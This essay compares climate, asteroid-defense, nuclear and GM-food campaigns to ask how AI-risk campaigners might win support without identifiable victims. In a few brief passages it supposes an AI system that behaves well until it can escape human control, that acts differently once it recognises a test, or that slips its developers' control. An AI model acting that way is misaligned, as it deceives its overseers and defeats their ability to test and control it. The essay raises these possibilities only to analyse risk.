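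In *Climate change-driven summer heat caused 16,500 additional deaths across Europe* (2025), the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reported an estimate for 854 European cities in the summer of 2025. The summer of 2026 was worse. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, by Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, estimated 50,391 heat deaths in the same number of cities from June to August. The researchers attributed 32,619 of them to climate change, according to Associated Press' *Europe's killer heat this summer claims 50,000 lives* (2026).

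All these dead are statistical victims, because the totals come from models rather than death certificates. Attribution science therefore helps campaigners win belief more than sympathy. A campaigner can now truthfully say that warming killed tens of thousands of Europeans last summer, but the research doesn't identify any particular victim whose widow could testify.

The exception is an event so extreme that it could hardly have happened in the old climate. Quilcaille and colleagues' central estimate is that warming made the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave more than 10,000 times as likely in the US part of the region, and the low end of their range is seven times. Even at seven times, warming would be responsible for six-sevenths of the risk, or about 86%. When the share is that high, it is reasonable to say that warming killed a particular person.

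### Naming the companies

Gilbert joked that global warming lacks a mustache, meaning that it has no villain. The oil industry was an obvious candidate, but campaigners needed to show that it had done something worse than sell a product nearly everyone bought.

In 2015 journalists at Inside Climate News, and a separate team working with the Los Angeles Times, reported that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s and warned executives about it. The company later spent years publicly casting doubt on climate science. Activists summed this up in the slogan "Exxon Knew". Exxon replied that the journalists had picked out misleading passages. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues checked the warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 and judged that 63% to 83% of them had been accurate.

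The documents served much the same purpose as Brown & Williamson's memo on nicotine. They let campaigners describe warming as something a company had concealed, which comes closer to the intent and moral violation that Gilbert thought were missing. They also gave governments grounds to sue. As of July 2026, 11 states and the District of Columbia had active lawsuits accusing oil and gas companies of deceiving the public, according to *First Wrongful Death Climate Case Against Big Oil Wins Major Rulings* (2026), a press release from the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that supports such cases. Documents don't guarantee a win, and New York State lost a fraud case against Exxon in 2019, though that case was about what the company had told investors rather than the public.

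Two studies from 2025 went further and estimated how much damage each company had done. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, simulated the world's temperature with and without one company's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel. From the difference, they calculated how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year had become, then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the income lost. They found that Chevron's emissions had warmed the planet by about 0.025°C by 2020 and had very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. For all 111 companies in the study, the best estimate was $28 trillion. Chevron could fairly object that drivers chose to burn its gasoline, and the calculation doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

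Quilcaille and colleagues did a similar analysis of 213 heat waves that passed their quality checks. They found that warming had made every one hotter and more likely, and that about a quarter would have been virtually impossible without warming. The 180 largest fossil fuel and cement producers accounted for about half of the added heat. Each producer had emitted enough to make possible at least 16 heat waves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

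Carbon Brief reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely but made the average heat wave only 0.04°C hotter. Both figures can be right because a little extra warming can turn a nearly impossible heat wave into a rare one. Scientific American notes that many of the estimates for single companies are very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heat waves are so rare.

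### What courts have accepted as a victim

A plaintiff in an American federal court generally has to show that they were injured, that the defendant caused the injury, and that the court has the power to order a remedy. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels. An appeals court agreed in 2020 that some of them had already been hurt. One had left home because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly evacuated because of floods. But they lost because two of the three judges thought that no court could order the government to remake its energy policy. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

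*Held v. Montana* went better for the plaintiffs. Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", and 16 young residents challenged a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. They won at trial in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in December 2024. They asked for much less than the *Juliana* plaintiffs did, since the judge only had to strike down a statute, which courts do routinely.

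The European Court of Human Rights had to decide who counts as a victim when a whole population is in danger. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heat. Four members also complained as individuals. In April 2024 the court refused the four women "victim status". To qualify, each would have had to show that climate change affected her with unusual intensity and that she urgently needed individual protection. The judges feared that a looser test would let almost anyone sue. They did let the association bring the case, and ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Both houses of the Swiss parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough.

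A lawyer suing over the risk of an AI catastrophe would face the same objection, that a danger to everyone gives no single person a special claim.

In 2021, in a case brought partly by young activists, Germany's constitutional court reasoned that the country's climate law postponed so much of the work of cutting emissions that people would face drastic restrictions on their freedom after 2030. The activists therefore didn't have to prove that a flood or heat wave had injured them. Within months the government and parliament had raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%. The Loop counts the ruling among the developments that followed the school strikes, though the strikes may not have influenced the judges. The court could reason this way because it had a carbon budget and could calculate roughly when that budget would run out. AI researchers have no comparable figure for how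 much more risk can be taken.

Cases that seek money from companies have done worse. In May 2025, Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* reported that only a small fraction of climate suits by citizens, cities and states worldwide had succeeded, and that none of the successful suits had led to liability damages.

Later that month, Misti Leon sued several oil companies over the death of her mother, Julie. On June 28, 2021, Seattle's third day in a row above 100°F, Julie Leon, 65, was driving home from a doctor's appointment. She was later found unresponsive in her car with the windows down, and the medical examiner ruled that she had died of overheating. According to WYSU's *Oil companies face a wrongful death suit tied to climate change* (2025), the Center for Climate Integrity believes this is the first lawsuit against oil companies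 over a person's death in a climate disaster. Climate campaigners now had an identified victim whom they could connect to named companies, 37 years after Hansen's testimony.

The companies argued that federal law barred the suit because it was really an attempt to regulate emissions. Trellis' *Judge Lets First-Ever Wrongful Death Climate Case Against Big Oil Head Toward Trial* reports that Judge Matthew Lapin rejected that argument on July 8, 2026, and allowed the two sides to start exchanging evidence. Lapin removed a pipeline company and ConocoPhillips from the case, but let Leon amend her claim against ConocoPhillips. The US Supreme Court was due to consider a climate suit from Boulder, Colorado, later in 2026, and a broad ruling for the oil companies there could put cases like Leon's at risk. If Leon's case reaches a jury, she will still have to connect each company's small share of the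 world's emissions to a death on one afternoon in Seattle.

### Does living through a disaster change minds?

Suffering extreme weather seems to make people only slightly more concerned about the climate, which is less than one would expect if a campaign needed victims. Brehm and Gruhl cite work by Roman Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that environmental concern in Europe rises by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points after an unusually dry or hot spell (one standard deviation beyond normal). That is less than the 1.2 points that followed a prominent protest. The comparison is rough, since an unusually hot month is not a deadly disaster, but it suggests that organized people can raise concern at least as effectively as bad weather.

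Hoffmann and colleagues found stronger effects in cooler parts of Europe than around the Mediterranean, and in richer regions than in poorer ones. In the United States, a 2016 study by David Konisky and colleagues found that only recent extreme weather made much difference to concern, so the effect seems to fade quickly.

Party loyalty also matters a good deal. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger studied how Californians voted on costly environmental measures after wildfires. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within five kilometers of a recent fire, which is a large effect for this kind of research, but the increase was concentrated in Democratic areas and was close to zero in strongly Republican ones. A nearby fire apparently persuades people who already accept that warming makes fires worse, while others may not connect the two. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, a serious accident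 could likewise fail to persuade half the country.

Voters' support for climate action has been hard to keep. The German Greens won 20.5% in the European election of May 2019, at the height of the school strikes, and 11.9% in 2024, after a pandemic, a war and a bitter argument about home heating. By then warming had produced many more victims, so a shortage of victims can't explain the fall. In the United States, Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits in 2025. Germany's tougher 2030 target, however, outlasted the protests that preceded it. A campaign whose support may fade would do well to get its demands into law while people are paying attention.

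### Why AI campaigners may not get the same help

Climate change harms people gradually. Each additional fraction of a degree makes some heat waves deadlier, so campaigners gain evidence and witnesses while most of the damage can still be prevented. The people who died in Seattle's 2021 heat wave were killed by extreme heat, which climate scientists expect to kill far more people later. Attributing an event to climate change also depends on this gradual change, because researchers need decades of temperature records to compare the event with what used to be normal.

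Unlike climate change, an AI catastrophe might not claim victims early. People who expect AI failures to start small would predict a series of accidents, each with its own victims, and if they are right, the climate campaign is a reasonable model. But a system that was trying to escape human control would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so the first clear case might be the catastrophe itself. The suicides over which families are now suing AI companies are a different kind of harm from humanity losing control, whereas a heat death in 2021 is the same kind of harm as the heat deaths of 2060.

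The school strikes are easier to copy because the strikers needed only a believable forecast about their own lives, not an injury they had already suffered. But they had the backing of nearly all climate scientists, and temperatures kept rising as those scientists had predicted. A teenager who strikes over AI today would be relying on experts who disagree widely about the risk.

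## How asteroid defense won funding with no living victims

Climate campaigners eventually found people who could speak as victims, but advocates of asteroid defense never have, because no asteroid has killed anyone in living memory. The United States still budgets about $300 million a year for planetary defense, which means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. This is an encouraging precedent for people who warn of an AI catastrophe, though the way the program got its funding makes it less so.

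### From dinosaurs to a search program

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction that contained far more iridium than normal. Iridium is rare in Earth's crust but common in asteroids. About a decade later, geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, roughly 200 kilometers wide. The dinosaurs were the closest thing asteroid defense had to victims, and their extinction was evidence that an impact could kill off most species on land.

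In 1981 NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts, and the first estimates of the risk were very rough. *Risk to Civilization* (Chapman and Morrison, 1989) reports that some participants put the chance of an impact destroying civilization at about 1 in 100,000 a year, but thought it could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million.

The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison later made the number firmer and easier to grasp. They explain the method in *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), written with Paul Slovic, the psychologist who drew the curves of psychic numbing. Counting craters on the Moon's dark plains shows how often objects of each size have struck over the past 3 billion years. From this they estimated that an object big enough to kill more than a quarter of humanity, mainly by ruining harvests, arrives about once every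 500,000 years. A person's yearly risk of dying this way is then at least 1 in 2 million (1/500,000 × 1/4), or about 1 in 20,000 over a century.

In a 1994 paper in the journal *Nature*, Chapman and Morrison compared the risk of dying from an asteroid impact with more familiar risks. Ball, in *Beware bolts from the blue*, a newspaper report from the time, said readers were as likely to die from an impact as in a plane crash. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* gives a version of the comparison that puts the chance of dying in a plane crash at 1 in 20,000 and from an impact at 1 in 40,000, between a flood and a tornado. The 1 in 40,000 figure assumes one impact every million years and may be a later revision. Either figure gave each reader a personal risk of dying in a disaster that nobody had experienced, and made that disaster look about as dangerous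 as several that governments already paid to prevent.

Congress had already told NASA in 1990 to study how to search for asteroids, after one several hundred meters wide passed close to Earth. Morrison's team proposed a project called Spaceguard, named after the one in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. Governments in the novel set up Spaceguard only after an asteroid kills 600,000 people in Italy. The real project would use six telescopes to find asteroids at least a kilometer wide. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in the 1990s that such a search was well worth its low cost, because a 1.5-kilometer asteroid would probably kill more than a billion people.

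In July 1994, pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched. Some left scars larger than Earth, and Astronomy (2025) calls the collision a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. That year a House committee asked NASA to catalog every object over a kilometer wide that crosses Earth's orbit, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. In 1998 NASA opened an office for the search and aimed to find 90% of these objects within ten years. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20% of the total.

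NASA reached 90% in 2011, three years late but on a budget of about $4 million a year for most of the search. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 874 and expected to find about 50 more, which puts the share found at roughly 95%. Brucker (2026) notes that none of the known ones currently threatens Earth.

### A law that Congress didn't pay for

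In December 2004 astronomers calculated that Apophis, a newly discovered asteroid about 340 meters wide, had a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. Few people noticed, because a tsunami had just killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Older images of Apophis soon ruled out a collision in 2029. A year later Congress passed a law that gave NASA the goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region, though it wouldn't end civilization.

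The search then got less than $4 million a year for another five years. That was less than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* from the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group. In 2009 a National Research Council committee found that the administration had requested no new money for the goal and Congress had provided none. Anderson (2009), writing for the Planetary Society, called this "typical government action". NASA thought it would need about $800 million to comply, according to Lincoln Daily News (2009).

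The budget began to rise in 2010. The more recent figures below come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Budget year | Planetary defense at NASA | Main reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | under $4 million | Time on ground telescopes |
| 2011 (request) | $20 million | Finding asteroids for astronauts to visit |
| 2014 (request) | $40 million | Finding a small asteroid to move near the Moon |
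| 2019 | about $150 million | Building the DART spacecraft |
| 2024 | $297 million | Building the NEO Surveyor telescope |
| 2026 (request) | $304 million | Building NEO Surveyor |
| 2028 (projection) | $81 million | Operating NEO Surveyor and ground surveys |

Public fear had little to do with these increases. The Obama administration had canceled a planned return to the Moon and wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find suitable ones. The DART mission later gave work to a Johns Hopkins laboratory in Maryland whose other spacecraft projects were ending. Congress began funding DART before NASA asked, probably because of Maryland's representatives. Casey Dreier, policy chief of The Planetary Society, concluded that "saving humanity wasn't enough" and that planetary defense needed some short-term use to get funding (The Planetary Society, 2023).

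Private campaigners had mixed success. In 2002 a group of scientists and former astronauts founded the B612 Foundation, which tried to raise about $450 million for a space telescope and eventually gave up. Brian May, the Queen guitarist and astrophysicist, helped found Asteroid Day, which began in 2015. It is held every June 30, the anniversary of the 1908 explosion that flattened a Siberian forest near the Tunguska River. The United Nations recognized the day in 2016. It probably helps keep asteroids in the news, but it's hard to connect it to any particular budget increase.

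On February 15, 2013, an object 18 meters wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the force of 30 atomic bombs. Nobody died. More than 1,000 people were hurt, many by flying glass, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The injured didn't start a movement for asteroid defense. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* links the explosion to NASA's decision to take formal responsibility for planetary defense in 2016. In its next budget request after the explosion, for 2014, NASA asked to double the money for asteroid searches to $40 million, but it tied the increase to its plan to move a small asteroid close to the Moon. Officials have generally responded to impacts and near misses with new laws and plans, but most of the money has come for other reasons.

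In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger one. NASA had decided beforehand that shortening the orbit by 73 seconds would count as a success. The crash shortened it by about 33 minutes, so planetary defense now had a method that had worked once on a real asteroid.

### The asteroid that had a 3% chance of hitting Earth

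A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. By late January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032 had passed 1%. NASA's rules require the agency to warn the White House and Congress when an object more than 10 meters wide reaches that level. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, also issued its first threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. The estimate peaked at 3.1% in February, according to Particle.news' *Webb Data Rules Out Lunar Impact by Asteroid 2024 YR4*, and fell to almost nothing by the end of the month.

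An asteroid that is going to miss Earth can look more dangerous for a while as the evidence improves, so this rise and fall doesn't mean that astronomers made a mistake. Early observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid could be on the day in question. Suppose every place in the band is equally likely and Earth takes up 1% of it, so the chance of impact is 1%. If new observations shrink the band to a third of its width and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations shrink the band again and Earth is now outside, the chance drops to zero.

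The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* notes that such an impact would not have threatened Earth but could have affected satellites and people working on or near the Moon. Astronomers photographed the asteroid twice with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and NASA (2026) announced that it would pass about 13,200 miles above the Moon's surface. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) estimates that the asteroid is about 61 meters wide and rules out a collision with Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

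A 1% chance of an impact that might destroy a city was enough to trigger official warnings. The median AI expert in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction, and no comparable rule required anyone to respond. Part of the reason is that any competent astronomer could recalculate the odds for 2024 YR4 from the published observations, but nobody can check the 5% that way.

### NEO Surveyor, Apophis and the 2026 budget

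The Inspector General found that by April 2025 NASA had discovered only about 45% of the objects at least 140 meters wide, up from 24% in 2014, leaving about 14,000 undiscovered. To find them, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat of asteroids too dark to reflect much light. It will also search closer to the Sun, where glare hides asteroids from telescopes on the ground. A shortage of funds delayed its launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The Space Review reports that it could launch as early as the fall of 2027, and NASA (2026) said in October that its sunshade was ready. The telescope should need 10 to 12 years to reach the 90% goal, so NASA would meet that goal nearly two decades after the legal deadline.

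Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*). That is about 1.2% of NASA's total budget of $24.44 billion (Tribou, *Defying Trump's NASA proposal, Congress looks to maintain budget*). For 2027, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46% (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*), but a committee bill summarized in May would still give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule (AGU, 2026). However, NASA projects that planetary defense funding will fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, and the Inspector General warned that a new spacecraft might not follow.

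On April 13, 2029, Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth, closer than many communications satellites, and people will be able to see it without a telescope. NASA had planned to study it with a spacecraft that had already brought back samples from another asteroid. In 2025, the White House proposed canceling that mission, while a House bill included $20 million for it (AGU, 2025). The European Space Agency is preparing its own mission. The Inspector General thought the flyby could win goodwill for planetary defense, which seems likely. AI campaigners have no comparable near miss that the public can watch on a date known years in advance.

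### How the danger became a budget item

Officials could fund the search without public outrage because scientists had presented the danger as the kind of problem government routinely handles. Anyone who doubted the calculated odds could see impact craters on the Moon through binoculars, or visit one more than a kilometer wide in Arizona.

Since 1999, astronomers have also used a simple scale, the Torino scale, to tell the public about each new object. It rates the object from 0 to 10 based on its chance of hitting Earth and the energy of the impact. Apophis reached 4, the highest rating so far, and 2024 YR4 reached 3, before both returned to 0. Each warning concerns one named asteroid on one date, so the public can identify the threat even though there is no identified victim. People also find out later whether the warning was a false alarm.

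The first step, searching for asteroids, cost only $4 million a year, so nobody had to be very worried to approve it. Searching also lowers the estimated risk, because an asteroid that astronomers have tracked and expect to miss Earth no longer counts toward it. If they have found 95% of the large asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, the remaining risk from large asteroids is about a twentieth of the original estimate.

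Engineers could also test deflection on an asteroid that threatened nobody. Sagan worried that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. But the public never had to accept a large sacrifice based on a forecast.

### Do Americans want asteroid defense or just agree with it?

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 Americans, 60% called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, the highest share for any of the nine tasks listed (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023, *Americans’ Views of Space*). Another 30% called it important but a lower priority. Only 12% gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon, and 11% to sending them to Mars. Democrats (64%) and Republicans (57%) gave asteroid monitoring top priority at similar rates, though they were far apart on monitoring the climate.

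Asteroid monitoring moved into first place in *Pew Poll* (2023) because the share who called climate monitoring a top priority fell from 63% in 2018 to 50%. The share for asteroid monitoring was 62% in 2018 and didn't rise after DART succeeded in 2022. *Pew Poll* suggests that DART's success may partly explain the new ranking, but Pew's figures don't support this very well.

These answers don't look like the public neglect that Wiener's theory predicts, but people give nothing up by agreeing with a pollster that NASA should watch for asteroids. Pew asked them to compare asteroids with other things NASA does, not with health care or rent, so the survey can't measure salience. A third of those surveyed had heard nothing about NASA in the past year. Support had also been at about 60% since at least 2018, and that wasn't enough to get the search finished by 2020.

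Some people have mobilized for asteroid defense, but most of them already loved space. The National Space Society and the Planetary Society wrote jointly to Congress in support of NEO Surveyor and gave their supporters a form for doing the same. The Planetary Society also trains members to lobby, and its briefing for them, *Day of Action Deep Prep*, says that planetary defense has only a "tenuous hold" on its funding. The Society's *Save NASA Science 2025* (2025) reports that advocacy actions increased tenfold that year. But the White House was threatening NASA science as a whole, so members may have been defending Mars rovers and space telescopes as much as the search for asteroids.

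### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Because nobody makes asteroids, asteroid campaigners have no one to be angry at, but nobody hires lobbyists to oppose them either. The companies and laboratories that work on planetary defense earn money from it, so they have good reason to ask for more. AI companies would have to pay for many of the rules that campaigners want, and some of those rules would delay or ban their most valuable products. An AI campaign therefore has to overcome a kind of opposition that the asteroid campaign never faced, and it may need public anger that asteroid advocates didn't need.

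A long pause in building more capable systems, if campaigners ask for one, could also cost companies and their investors far more than NEO Surveyor's $1.6 billion, which is spread over many years and which taxpayers barely notice. It would also mean giving up or postponing whatever benefits the systems would have brought. Asteroid defense is a better parallel for cheaper measures, such as having government staff test new models or making companies report dangerous incidents. Like the early asteroid search, these would be worthwhile even to an official who thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

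Unlike AI experts, asteroid experts now broadly agree about the odds of a catastrophe. But at the 1981 workshop the highest plausible estimate was more than 3,000 times the lowest, and scientists had only partly narrowed the range when NASA began its search. So officials will sometimes pay for a modest first step before experts agree on the odds. However, asteroid researchers could narrow the range by counting craters and finding more asteroids. AI researchers can study how present systems fail, but they have no record of past catastrophes to count.

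A successful test is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for asteroid defense. NASA could practice on Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid, and learn something useful about deflecting a dangerous one, because asteroids follow the same laws of motion whether or not they are being tested. It's much less clear that results from harmless AI models apply to dangerous ones. An AI system might behave well in a test because it recognized the test, and a safety method that works on today's models might fail on a more capable one.

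Despite these differences, the asteroid campaign is good evidence that officials can act on expert warnings without a mass movement. A few scientists, members of Congress and NASA managers pressed the issue for about three decades, and by the end of that time NASA had found nearly all the largest asteroids and moved a small one. AI campaigners who prefer briefing legislative staff to organizing protests can fairly cite this example.

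But the 140-meter search shows the risk of relying on officials alone. The Inspector General concluded that NASA missed the 2020 deadline because the search was underfunded, "despite public support for planetary defense" and clear direction from Congress. As of May 2025, NASA's planetary defense office had one full-time civil servant. Missing the deadline had almost no political consequences, since hardly any voters were keeping track. In 1988, ACT UP would have protested outside a health agency that was two decades late on a legal deadline.

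The delay in asteroid defense will probably prove harmless. An object at least 140 meters wide hits Earth about once every 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a 20-year delay is roughly 1 in 1,000. Leaving an AI safety law unfunded for that long would be too risky for someone who shares Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe and expects very capable systems soon.

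## How a danger can frighten people before anyone is hurt

Asteroid defense could get by with quiet official support, but AI campaigners face rich opponents and may need a frightened public too. A danger can frighten people even when it has no victims. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, and scientists expected it to cause few if any cancers, but it hardened opposition to nuclear power and led to years of costly new regulation.

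### Dread and unknown risk

Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, which used Three Mile Island as an example, summed up a decade of research on why people fear some hazards more than others. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in a typical year than anything else on the list. They ranked it riskiest because they were thinking about what a disastrous year would be like.

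The experts' rankings followed annual deaths fairly closely, but the public's followed other qualities of the hazards. Slovic and his colleagues had people rate 81 hazards on 18 such qualities, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to rise and fall together. Most of the qualities fell into two groups. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if it seems uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic, and unfair in who benefits and who suffers. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it is new, invisible, poorly understood by science, and slow to cause harm. Nuclear weapons scored very high on dread risk, and genetic engineering scored high on unknown risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

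Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested the idea on 1,004 hazards, including AI. Ratings on nine of these qualities explained 81.8% of the variation in the hazards' average risk ratings. Some of that overlap is to be expected, since "how fatal is it?" is nearly the same question as "how risky is it?" The dread group held up well, but the unknown group wasn't clearly separate, and newness was tied to dread at least as closely as to the second factor. So dread seems to be the part of Slovic's account that campaigners can rely on.

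An AI catastrophe would have almost every quality on the list. People wouldn't choose to be exposed to it and couldn't control it. It would be new, fatal and catastrophic, and experts don't understand it well. But people usually form their impression of "AI" from a chatbot that they chose to use and find helpful, and a chatbot has hardly any of these qualities. In 2023 YouGov polling described by Rethink Priorities (2024), Americans could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and about 17% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change.

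More recent surveys come closer to measuring unknown risk than dread. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) reports surveys in which Americans rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general. AI scientists got their worst score on unintended consequences, 2.33 in 2025, about half a point below scientists in general. But respondents were judging the people doing the research, and they may have been thinking of lost jobs or deepfakes.

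Slovic also argued that an accident can alarm people far beyond the harm it does if they take it as a sign of worse to come. A small accident with a poorly understood technology can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because everyone understands trains. An AI system that escaped its developers' control for a week and hurt nobody could therefore help AI campaigners as Three Mile Island helped opponents of nuclear power.

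### Europe's refusal of genetically modified food

Europe's response to genetically modified (GM) food suggests that this kind of fear can change policy. Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops or foods, although nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill. National governments created this de facto moratorium without a law, by refusing to let approvals through. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, announced that they would block any more approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The public was still opposed in 2010, when 61% of Europeans in a Eurobarometer survey disagreed that GM food should be encouraged and 23% agreed.

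In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labeled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well, so newness alone didn't cause the later opposition. Later that year American exporters began shipping GM soybeans mixed in with ordinary ones, and shoppers could no longer tell what they were eating. Greenpeace protested at the ports, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food". In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, though the Royal Society later judged the work flawed. By 1999 the supermarkets had stopped selling the purée. Slovic's account fits this sequence fairly well, because shoppers who had been choosing the risk now had it imposed on them.

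Europe did have victims, though from a different food scandal. In March 1996 the British government admitted that beef from cattle with mad cow disease had probably given ten young people a fatal brain disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. When officials said that GM food was safe too, people had a good reason not to believe them. Americans had no such scandal and ate GM food for years without much protest.

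The objection is strong, but mad cow disease doesn't explain where opposition to GM food was greatest. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Austria didn't find its first case of mad cow disease until 2001. Britain, where most of the victims died, later became less hostile to GM food than Austria or Greece. Mad cow disease probably made Europeans more suspicious of regulators, and campaigners then used that suspicion against a product that had harmed nobody. The case shows that a danger can frighten people before it has victims of its own, but it can't show that a public with no recent reason for distrust would have reacted the same way.

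GM food was also easy to give up. The first GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, and a shopper who refused them lost almost nothing. Supermarkets could find other suppliers. People would lose more by giving up more capable AI systems, so the same amount of dread would probably have less effect.

### Imagining an outcome can make it seem likelier

Wiener partly blamed the neglect of extreme risks on the lack of any past case to recall. Campaigners might supply an imaginary case instead. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students before the 1976 election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though neither group had learned anything new about the race. Carroll's explanation was that an event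 seems more likely once it is easier to picture.

Asking people to imagine a danger can also make it seem less likely, if they find it hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students asked to imagine catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to get it. Those asked to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to get it, apparently because they found it hard to picture. If an audience is asked to imagine "loss of control to a misaligned superintelligence" and can't picture it, they may come away less worried than before.

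These were small experiments on students, like the ones behind the identifiable-victim effect that later failed to replicate, and the students imagined ordinary events. A better test would be a whole country imagining its own destruction on the same evening, and something close to that happened in 1983.

### What *The Day After* did to its audience

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors in the nearby town of Lawrence die slowly of radiation sickness. More than 80 million Americans watched. The film showed them invented individuals (a farming family, a doctor, a student and an airman) instead of a death toll. Groups campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons saw it as free advertising. They organized viewing parties, prepared discussion guides and trained their members for interviews.

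Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on defense, armaments and nuclear war hardly changed. The researchers also looked at communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement forming. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose arms build-up the film's admirers had hoped to discredit. *Time* magazine reported a poll in which people thought nuclear war less likely after watching, the opposite of what one would expect from Carroll's experiment.

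Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, so the weeks of public argument probably caused some of them, and it is hard to tell how much the film itself contributed.

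The two sets of findings are compatible. The film seems to have changed how people felt and what they said they would do, without changing which policies they favored or producing much visible action. It also had little room to persuade, because people already knew from Hiroshima what the bomb does, and about a million had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. Far fewer people have a settled view of an AI catastrophe, so a film about one could change more minds. But unlike *The Day After*, it would also have to convince viewers that the danger was real.

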